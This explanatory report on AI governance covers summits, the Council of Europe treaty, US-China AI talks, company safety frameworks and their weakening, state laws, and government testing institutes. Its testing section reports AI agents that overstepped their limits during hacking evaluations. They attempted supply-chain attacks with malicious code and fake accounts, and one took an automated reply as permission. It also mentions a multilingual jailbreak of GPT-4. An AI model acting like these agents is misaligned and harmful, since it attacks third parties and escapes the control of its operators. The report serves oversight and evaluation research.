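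Some researchers who care about regulation also welcomed the move away from existential threats. In *The Paris AI Summit*, the Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green approve of it but still consider Paris a missed opportunity for global governance. People who lose a benefit because of faulty software may reasonably feel that Bletchley spent too much time on hypothetical disasters.

The defenders are right about access, but wide participation is less impressive when signing requires no concessions. Russia and Ukraine both signed in New Delhi, as did Iran and Israel. Countries at war or close to it can agree on a text like this because it settles none of their disputes. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, points out that frontier development happens almost entirely in the United States and, to a lesser extent, China, so nothing forces those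 two countries to listen to the others.

Governments could also have addressed both subjects. At Bletchley, a large group signed a broad declaration, while a smaller group, including the countries with the leading companies, discussed testing. India could have repeated that arrangement, with all the countries discussing access and a dozen meeting separately on dangerous capabilities.

### What is planned for Geneva

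Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on June 21 and 22, 2027. After the Paris summit, some European officials had told CSIS that they were considering asking for the summits to end and working through existing international bodies instead.

No draft declaration for the Geneva summit is known yet. The most useful change would be to start with a report on what each government did after the last summit, which none of the four declarations required. *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), from DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, notes that the New Delhi summit created no means of enforcement. It asks a separate UN dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, for "measurable indicators", which the Geneva summit needs just as much.

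### How a binding treaty compares

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries separate from the EU, has written a treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. The first signatories included the EU, Britain, Israel and the United States, then under President Biden.

The convention requires governments to make sure that AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law at every stage from design to retirement. Its more specific duties resemble the rules that Canada and the United States set for their own agencies. Each country must:

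- keep records on systems that could significantly affect human rights, and give the people affected enough information to contest a decision;
- give those people an effective way to complain to an authority;
- assess and reduce risks, and consider whether some uses need a pause or a ban;
- have an effective and independent body to oversee compliance;
- report to the other members within two years of joining, and regularly after that.

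A country does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defense. Research on systems not yet in use is mostly exempt, unless the tests could interfere with people's rights.

The treatment of companies was the hardest part to negotiate. The United States and several allies wanted the treaty to cover mainly public bodies. Under the compromise, the duties always apply to governments and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each country must declare whether it will apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures", which could mean a strict national law or a few pages of guidelines. A government can change its declaration later.

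Even so, the convention uses "shall" where the summit texts use "take note of", and a government that joins must make sure its own law complies. In some countries, people can then rely on the treaty in court. But the convention has no international court of its own and sets no penalties. Members are supposed to settle disputes with each other by negotiation or other peaceful means.

The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. A year after it opened for signature, more than a dozen governments had signed it but none had ratified it. Whether any have ratified it since is unconfirmed. The United States looks very unlikely to ratify it while Trump is in office, given Kratsios's remarks in New Delhi. A treaty can therefore take years to become binding, which is the main practical argument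 for declarations.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, which build nearly all frontier models, have also negotiated directly. Biden and Xi Jinping, China's president, met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published that wording. The statement required little of either government, because neither can verify that the other is complying and neither is known to have planned to let a machine make the decision. But because the statement is specific and in writing, a later leader would find it embarrassing to violate it openly.

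A near miss in spring 2026 showed that the danger extends beyond nuclear weapons. CNN reported it that September, and 虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, retells it. During the conflict between the United States and Iran, an American military analyst used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and found it had no basis. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

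Two days after CNN's report, American and Chinese officials met in New York for eight hours of talks. On September 25, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The commentary suggests that the ship was the reason for the channel. The dates fit, but neither government has linked the two, and chatbots had caused many other incidents that summer.

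The two announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost the same except for the name of the technology. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), said the two leaders had agreed to use that term. China's State Council wrote "AI" throughout.

This difference is harmless, but others could cause trouble. The Huxiu commentary reports that the governments had not settled who decides whether an incident is a serious threat to national security, or whether each side may set its own threshold for reporting one. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the American side, but China had not clearly said who his counterpart would be. The arrangement also leaves out American export controls on chips, the main source of conflict over AI, because the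 US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, kept them off the agenda.

A channel between governments is useful only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, China refused the US defense secretary's request to speak to his counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) sensibly argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis begins. Regular calls about small incidents would show whether the channel works. By early December 2026, neither government was known to have used the channel.

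### Where the accounts of Shenzhen differ

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, their third summit of the year according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced chips just beforehand. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke compared what each side said about AI afterward, and other reports fill in the rest:

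| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Common rules | Some "joint guardrails" are needed; Trump gave no details | The two countries should keep AI "always under human control" |
| Military decisions | Humans must always be involved, according to Bessent | No written confirmation known |
| Wider cooperation | Trump opposes global regulation | Xi wants the two countries to coordinate on safety |

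Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also presents the two leaders as far apart, which makes Bessent's claim the most surprising result of the meeting. He told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work.

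If Bessent's account is right, the agreement covers far more than the Lima statement, but its commitment is weaker. Being "involved" in a decision is a much lower standard than controlling it. In the cargo ship case, humans were involved at every step, yet they nearly boarded the ship because they believed the chatbot. A useful agreement would have to specify who checks the machine's work, how much time they get and which decisions it covers.

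The promise would also seem inconsistent with the Pentagon's refusal earlier in the year to accept Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare. Officials may only have wanted to keep a legal option open, but a Chinese negotiator would ask about it.

### Whether soft law works between states

A text that no court enforces can still change what governments do. A government may keep a promise because breaking it would hurt its reputation. Countries may adopt a declaration's definitions so that their laws are compatible. Lawmakers may later make a voluntary promise binding. The classic example is the non-binding Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. Governments wrote much of it into two treaties in 1966, which entered into force in 1976. A 28-year process would be too slow for frontier models, which become obsolete within months.

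Reputational pressure has had little visible effect on states. Britain's refusal to sign the Paris summit declaration drew some criticism at home, including a warning from the fact-checking charity Full Fact that the country risked its credibility on safe AI, but a UK trade body praised the decision. Britain and the United States, which had also refused in Paris, both signed in New Delhi a year later, and nobody seems to have held the earlier refusals against them.

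The Seoul summit allows a rough comparison between governments and companies because both had the same deadline, the Paris summit. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks by then, and CSIS found that many did. The ministers stated only an "ambition" to develop proposals on thresholds, so they broke no clear promise when no proposals appeared. Some companies had already written frameworks before Seoul, so the summit doesn't fully explain the difference. Still, the contrast suggests that nonbinding promises work better when they specify a document and a date.

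Governments have made more progress on **shared definitions**, although the summits were not the main source. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted nonbinding AI principles in 2019. Its definition of an AI system, revised in 2023, shaped the definitions in the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention. The summits may have helped spread the idea that biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control are the main dangers of frontier models. But Biden's executive order had listed the same three dangers a few days before the Bletchley summit, so it is hard to tell which text influenced later laws.

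**Codification** is the best evidence. California's SB 53 requires frameworks much like the ones companies promised in Seoul, and New York's RAISE Act will require them too from January 2027. Companies had already shown that they could write such documents, so it was harder for them to argue that the duty was impossible. But lawmakers might have come up with the requirement on their own, and neither law grew out of anything the governments in Seoul had promised to do themselves.

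The Federal Communications Commission could still override California's rule by adopting the disclosure standard that Trump wants, if the courts upheld it. That would leave only the voluntary promise the companies made in Seoul.

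## What companies promised at the Seoul and New Delhi summits

Companies made a firmer promise at the Seoul summit than governments did. On May 21, 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which required each to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 10 and 11, 2025. Ten signatories were North American: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. Zhipu signed even though the Chinese government did not join the ministers' statement at the same summit.

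### What the Seoul text commits a company to

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which has eight numbered paragraphs. The first four contain the main steps. Each company promises to:

1. assess a model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them, and explain how it chose them;
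3. explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds, including by protecting model weights;
4. set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and not develop or deploy the model at all if it can't keep the risks below that level.

The other paragraphs cover improving these methods, assigning staff and money to them, reporting on them publicly, and explaining how outsiders are involved, "if at all". The companies also restated the 2023 White House commitments.

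The promise to hold back a dangerous model is probably the strictest that AI companies have made to any government. But each company chooses its own thresholds for danger, with advice from its home government only "as appropriate", so it could set them so high that no model is likely to reach them.

The text also lets companies change their approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII" if they give their reasons publicly. The promise not to deploy is in paragraph IV, so a company could argue that it may drop even that promise if it explains why.

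### Who met the deadline

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the most useful comparison of the frameworks, though it is not a neutral observer because it proposed such policies itself in 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) reports that three signatories had detailed frameworks before the Seoul summit. The December 2025 edition lists 12 companies, ten of them from the original 16 signatories.

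| Framework | Original signatories |
|---|---|
| Published before Seoul | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Published by the end of February 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver; xAI, but only as a draft |
| Not on METR's list in December 2025 | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

xAI gave itself three months to finish its draft and took about six. Four more companies joined the commitments after Seoul: the American companies Magic and Nvidia, which have published frameworks, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI, which are not on METR's list. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) added new names as late as February 7, 2025, three days before the deadline.

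The companies promised to publish their frameworks on time and to include specific content in them. METR checked whether the 12 frameworks contained nine common elements, but did not assess their quality. All 12 described safeguards for released models. Nine set capability thresholds, nine specified when the company would halt a release, and eight specified when it would halt development. Only six of the original 16 signatories had all three of these elements: Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

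### How a framework works, using Anthropic's

Anthropic's framework is the oldest and one of the most detailed. The current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets four thresholds, which a model crosses if it could:

- significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
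- replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones;
- plausibly carry out sabotage, with the access people have given it, that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely;
- automate the work of top research teams, or dramatically speed it up.

For now, Anthropic applies the last of these only to AI research. It counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation.

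Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one. If developers in a normal year use three times as much compute and their algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so Anthropic would have to observe or expect roughly that much in a single year. Doubling the number of researchers, or the work each one does, would not necessarily achieve that.

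For each threshold, the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do in one column and what it thinks the whole industry should do in another. The columns differ most for automated research. Anthropic recommends that every developer at that level have security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers. Anthropic itself promises to fund ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, have AI search the logs for problems, and test its models for dangerous goals. It says it "cannot commit" to following the industry column unilaterally.

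Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers its models, safeguards and the remaining danger. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the company can go ahead. If their case relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the report must also be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board.

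An outside reviewer must examine the report if a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version omits important evidence. The reviewer sees a nearly complete version, has 30 days to comment publicly, and must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. At least 200 employees see the full report, which makes it harder for executives to hide a problem from everyone.

This covers most of the steps in the Seoul text. It doesn't include an unconditional promise to stop.

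### How the promise to pause became conditional

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, promised that the company would pause development and deployment if its models reached the next level of capability without adequate safeguards, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research group.

Anthropic made smaller changes first. In October 2024, it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed tests. In May 2025, eight days before first applying its main security standard to a model, it narrowed the standard to no longer cover threats from sophisticated insiders.

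On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the unconditional pause. An executive's explanation, quoted by Semafor, was that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." The company now promises to delay a model that has crossed the automated research threshold in only two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
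- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

Anthropic argues that a company that stops development alone may make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest safeguards would then set the pace and the company that stopped could no longer do safety research on the best models. This is a serious argument, but it applied equally in May 2024, when Anthropic and 15 other companies promised not to deploy models above their thresholds, regardless of what competitors did.

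Conditional promises could work if several companies made them and could check on one another. Each would then hold back knowing that the others were doing the same. But Anthropic's promise requires strong evidence about *all* relevant competitors, so one secretive company is enough to release Anthropic from it.

OpenAI moved in the same direction in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, concluded that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. One of its reviewers, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said companies were planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His description is too harsh for Anthropic's policy, which still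 requires the company to explain why it thinks the benefits outweigh the risks.

Anthropic has also tightened some rules. In February it added Risk Reports and external review. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review and has had to approve the reviewer. These changes make it easier to find out that a model is dangerous, but they don't require anyone to stop it.

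### What happened when Anthropic reached a threshold

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which based the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress. The day before, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

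The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic then postponed the main training of its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new frontier models. The company will also wait 14 days after training an advanced model before using it to help build better ones. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days.

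The framework probably did not require any of this. Its delay for a leading company applies only if no competitor is close, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Amodei described the postponement as voluntary and said no security incident had prompted it. The postponement let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, which suggests that the extra time was useful.

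Outside review worked less well than the policy implies. Anthropic gave METR extensive access, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the public version leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it to avoid helping rivals develop AI faster. That is a fair reason in this case, since the evidence was about how to speed up AI research, but readers have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they can't see.

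In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now wants Congress to pass a law requiring risk assessments, audits, evaluators who work inside companies, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He still considers a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable".

### How outsiders grade the frameworks

The Future of Life Institute's index rates nine companies on 37 indicators, four of which cover safety frameworks. Seven experts graded the companies using evidence collected up to June 3, 2026, and the institute averaged their grades. The table combines the grades from the institute's two-page summary with the list of Seoul signatories.

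| Company | Signed in Seoul? | Safety framework | Overall | Overall, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, through Google | C | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | C- | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | Yes, as Zhipu AI | D- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | Yes | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F | D |
| Mistral | Yes | F | F | Not graded |

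Whether a company signed the Seoul commitments is a poor predictor of its grade for frameworks. Z.ai signed but still had not published a framework more than a year after the deadline, and it received the same grade as Alibaba, which never signed. Reviewers also told Mistral to publish a framework.

The reviewers' complaints are more useful than the letter grades. They found no procedure at xAI that connects a crossed threshold to a decision about release. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its internal safety advisers. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear who could stop a release without the executives' agreement. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, and each reviewer could weight the indicators as they liked, so the difference between a C and a C+ means little, but anyone can check whether Z.ai has published a framework.

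Academic researchers have given similarly low scores. In 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, compared the 12 published frameworks with 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice from each of the others would have scored only 52%, so the industry had not yet worked out some of the basics, such as a numerical limit on acceptable risk.

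### The New Delhi and Hiroshima promises

At the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, companies agreed to publish anonymized, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, Fortune reports. This promise was part of the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The findings are meant to provide evidence on "jobs, skills, productivity, and economic transformation", according to India's technology ministry, quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. The companies also agreed to strengthen tests of how well their systems work across languages and cultural contexts.

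It is harder to establish who signed, and outsiders need to know this to hold a company to its promises. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* names four Indian participants, Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket, but doesn't name the "global frontier AI firms" that joined them.

A researcher with the full list could look for a usage report and for test results by language. But no deadline is known, and companies can choose their own tools and evaluation methods, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*. A company could therefore say it had kept the promise whether it tested a model in 50 languages with native speakers or machine-translated a few English questions into Hindi. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had published large studies of how people use their chatbots, so for them the promise about usage data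 mostly described what they already did.

The language promise is the more valuable of the two. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first of its kind and credits years of work by language researchers and advocates. The promise could also improve safety. In 2023, researchers at Brown University got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time by translating harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. A company that tested only whether its chatbot gives good farming advice in Zulu would miss this weakness, and the New Delhi text, as far as its published summaries show, does not require tests of safeguards. It also sets no thresholds and contains no promise to hold back a model.

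The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed on a broader code of conduct in October 2023. This Hiroshima Process code lists 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, including testing for risks, reporting incidents and labeling AI-generated content. In February 2025, the OECD opened a reporting scheme in which companies answer a common set of questions about how they apply the code, and about 20 organizations submitted reports that spring. Their answers are easier to compare than a dozen frameworks with different structures. But taking part is voluntary, the OECD publishes the answers without auditing them, and the scheme has no penalty for companies that leave out their bad practices.

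### How state laws turned frameworks into a duty

GovAI describes the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Illinois has since passed a similar law, SB 315.

California requires a developer to publish and follow a framework only if it has trained a model above the compute threshold from Biden's order and has annual revenue above $500 million. New York's requirements also apply only to companies with revenue above that level. Smaller companies that signed in Seoul, probably including Inflection AI, therefore have no such duty in either state.

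| Text | What it requires besides a published framework | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Not developing or deploying a model whose risks stay above the company's threshold | Frameworks due February 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Following the framework; reporting critical safety incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Reporting critical safety incidents within 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
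| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual independent audits, from 2028 | Start of 2027 |

The most important difference from the Seoul commitments is that California's law doesn't specify when a company must stop. A company's framework must describe how it defines its thresholds and reduces the risks, but the company decides what to do when a model crosses a threshold. The law requires a company to pause if its framework says it will, but a company that commits only to "consider all relevant factors" can release the model after considering them. The Seoul text is stricter about what companies should do, but no court will enforce it.

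Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment to pause less than two months after California's SB 53 took effect, though no public evidence connects the two and the company's stated reason was competition. Its Responsible Scaling Policy says that Anthropic addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents, which are therefore a better guide to its legal obligations. Breaking a promise in the policy would not necessarily break the law.

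The laws do make it harder for companies to neglect their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noticed that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. California also requires a company that makes an important change to its framework to publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days, which makes the public explanations promised in Seoul a legal duty.

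Illinois goes furthest in checking what companies do. According to Morrison Foerster, its law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor could find out whether a company ran the tests described in its published framework and acted on the results, which readers can't learn from the framework alone. But a company could still pass by following a weak framework, unless lawmakers also set minimum standards for what a framework must contain.

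## Testing institutes and scientific panels that governments set up

Some governments have institutes that test frontier models, so officials don't have to rely on what developers report. The best known is Britain's AI Security Institute, which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Governments have also set up scientific panels, which summarize other people's research and don't run tests.

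### What the British institute does

An AI safety institute tests models for dangerous abilities, develops better tests and advises its government. Britain's AI Security Institute grew out of a task force that Sunak set up earlier in 2023 with £100 million. It describes itself as a directorate of the science department, so it is not a regulator. By 2025 it had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, far more than its American counterpart, CAISI. More recent figures are unconfirmed. The institute pays less than AI companies, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with bringing top technical talent into government.

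In February 2025, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would focus on threats such as weapons and crime, not bias or free speech.

The institute has no power to make a company hand over a model or to block a release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had yet to let it test new models before release. Access has improved a lot since then, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute's tests of unreleased models have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised a law within a year to make the companies' testing agreements binding, but no such law is known to have passed.

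It found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap stays at four to seven months, the White House review framework delays the spread of a dangerous hacking ability by only about half a year, because it exempts open-weight models.

### The test of GPT-6 Astra

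The institute designed its best-known test after an accident in July 2026, when Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol acted against real people during hacking challenges. According to the institute's incident report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the models took 19 such actions in 122 attempts at two challenges. None succeeded, and the institute knew of no real harm. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that the target relies on. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted.

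The institute then checked how often OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, would do the same thing. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, describe the method:

1. A language model wrote 100 scenarios. In each, an agent has to solve a hard hacking challenge on a few named networks, and someone seems to have left the internet connection on by accident.
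2. Most scenarios open with a summary of the agent's earlier work. One lists more than 19 hours of failed attempts. None of the suggested next steps mentions a supply-chain attack.
3. Other language models simulate everything the agent touches, including websites and people, so it can't harm anyone.
4. The testers ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off.

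The UK AISI set aside the ten scenarios that had most often triggered attacks in early testing and used the other 90 to measure how often models attacked overall. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). GPT-5.5 never did, though the institute tested it on fewer scenarios.

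In a typical attack, Astra identified open-source software that the target used, found its maintainer and wrote malicious code for the software. It then created a fake GitHub account and submitted the code for the maintainer's approval, sometimes after sending a few harmless contributions. Many runs ended earlier because the model couldn't get past a simulated CAPTCHA, so longer runs might have produced more attacks.

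The 29.2% figure is weak evidence of how often Astra would attack anyone in ordinary use, because the testers wrote scenarios likely to provoke attacks and removed the safeguards. The comparison between models is more informative because all of them faced the same kind of situation.

The wording of the instructions also mattered a great deal. They listed the networks that the agent could attack and a few that it could not, but did not mention the public internet. When the testers added one sentence ruling out anything not listed, full attacks in the ten worst scenarios fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Most of the attacks therefore depended on this gap in the instructions, but a model that ignores a clear prohibition in 8% of these runs is still dangerous.

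In those ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs. The only reply was an automated message telling it to use its best judgment. In 44% of runs it treated that message as permission, sometimes after noting that no human had written it. The two older models never asked for permission.

Astra often questioned whether its surroundings were real, which is the main reason to doubt the results. If it attacked because it had recognized a simulation, the test is weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. Souly and colleagues accept that this may explain some of the attacks, and perhaps some of the increase over earlier models. But Astra also attacked targets that it had described as probably real, and some of its evidence for a simulation was false. In one run, it called a code fake for having 63 characters instead of the normal 64, but the code did have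 64.

### What OpenAI did about it

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, and the institute published its full study 25 days later. OpenAI had early results from the institute before launch and reported them in Astra's system card, the document that describes the model's tests and risks.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists new protections at launch. The company monitors every customer session in which the model uses tools, has isolated its internal systems more strictly, and now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. As far as is known, OpenAI has announced no change in response to the full study.

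The overview also calls Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitors flagged serious misbehavior about half as often for Astra as for Sol. Both this finding and the institute's could be right, though they seem to conflict, because a model has more reason to attack a stranger's software during a nearly impossible hacking challenge than during routine coding. The institute could only publish its results, whereas a regulator could have made OpenAI investigate the difference before launch.

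OpenAI kept cooperating afterward. On December 1, the AI Security Institute published its results. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) again tested the models without their cyber safeguards. Both models broke into a simulated company network that experts had reviewed for security and that had no deliberately planted weaknesses.

### Why testers get different results

The United Kingdom coordinates an international network of similar bodies. Its ten members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

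The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that Britain took over as coordinator. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says the network now concentrates on the science of evaluation. The new name fits this narrower aim. Dropping "safety" probably also made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network. NIST (2026) describes CAISI's role there partly as advocating for US interests.

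Members have run three joint testing exercises. The second, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), an Australian government page. The third and largest covered AI agents. It mainly examined the testing methods, and it kept the models anonymous. AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* gives the results:

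| What could change a score | What the testers found |
|---|---|
| Temperature, a setting for how random the output is | One model did worse as it rose; the other barely changed |
| How much text an agent may process per attempt | Doubling the limit to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes |
| Bugs in the test environment | Agents ran into them on 13–40% of the tasks they failed |
| Using an AI model as the judge | Two AI judges disagreed with human graders about 23% and 28% of the time, and were too lenient in most languages |
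| Language | Safeguards were slightly stronger in English overall, but not in every category |

These studies are small and cover few models, so the exact percentages don't matter much. But they show that two competent institutes could test the same model and reach different conclusions about its safety, and a company could then quote the more flattering one. In the Astra study, for example, a single sentence in the instructions cut the attack rate in the worst scenarios by more than four-fifths.

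The exercise also suggests that a model may behave well in conversation but not as an agent. The better of the two models passed at most 57% of the agent safety tasks in any language, while the highest pass rates in an earlier exercise with conversational tasks were about 99%. The tasks and models differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on good practice. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes the guidance, which covers choosing a test's purpose, using comparable settings, eliciting a model's full abilities and keeping proper records. It is meant for outside evaluators, so the auditors that six American companies have promised to hire by the end of December could use it, though nothing requires them to. The network still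 plans to develop more detailed advice on agents.

Not all members follow the network's ideals. Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports, and shortly afterward Canada's institute argued that evaluators should publish as much as they safely can.

### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley, governments also commissioned a review of the science. To lead it, the British government chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, the highest honor in computing. About 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated a member of an advisory panel, but the scientists decide what the report says. The British institute provides the support staff.

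An interim version of the International AI Safety Report appeared before the Seoul summit in May 2024. The first full report, by 96 experts, followed in January 2025, and a second in February 2026. The reports describe what general-purpose models can do, what risks they pose and how well safeguards work. They also record where experts disagree, but do not recommend policies.

The 2025 report described an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, they may impose rules that turn out to be unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may act too late. This framing is useful, but the report avoids recommendations, so a minister can't learn from it which mistake is worse.

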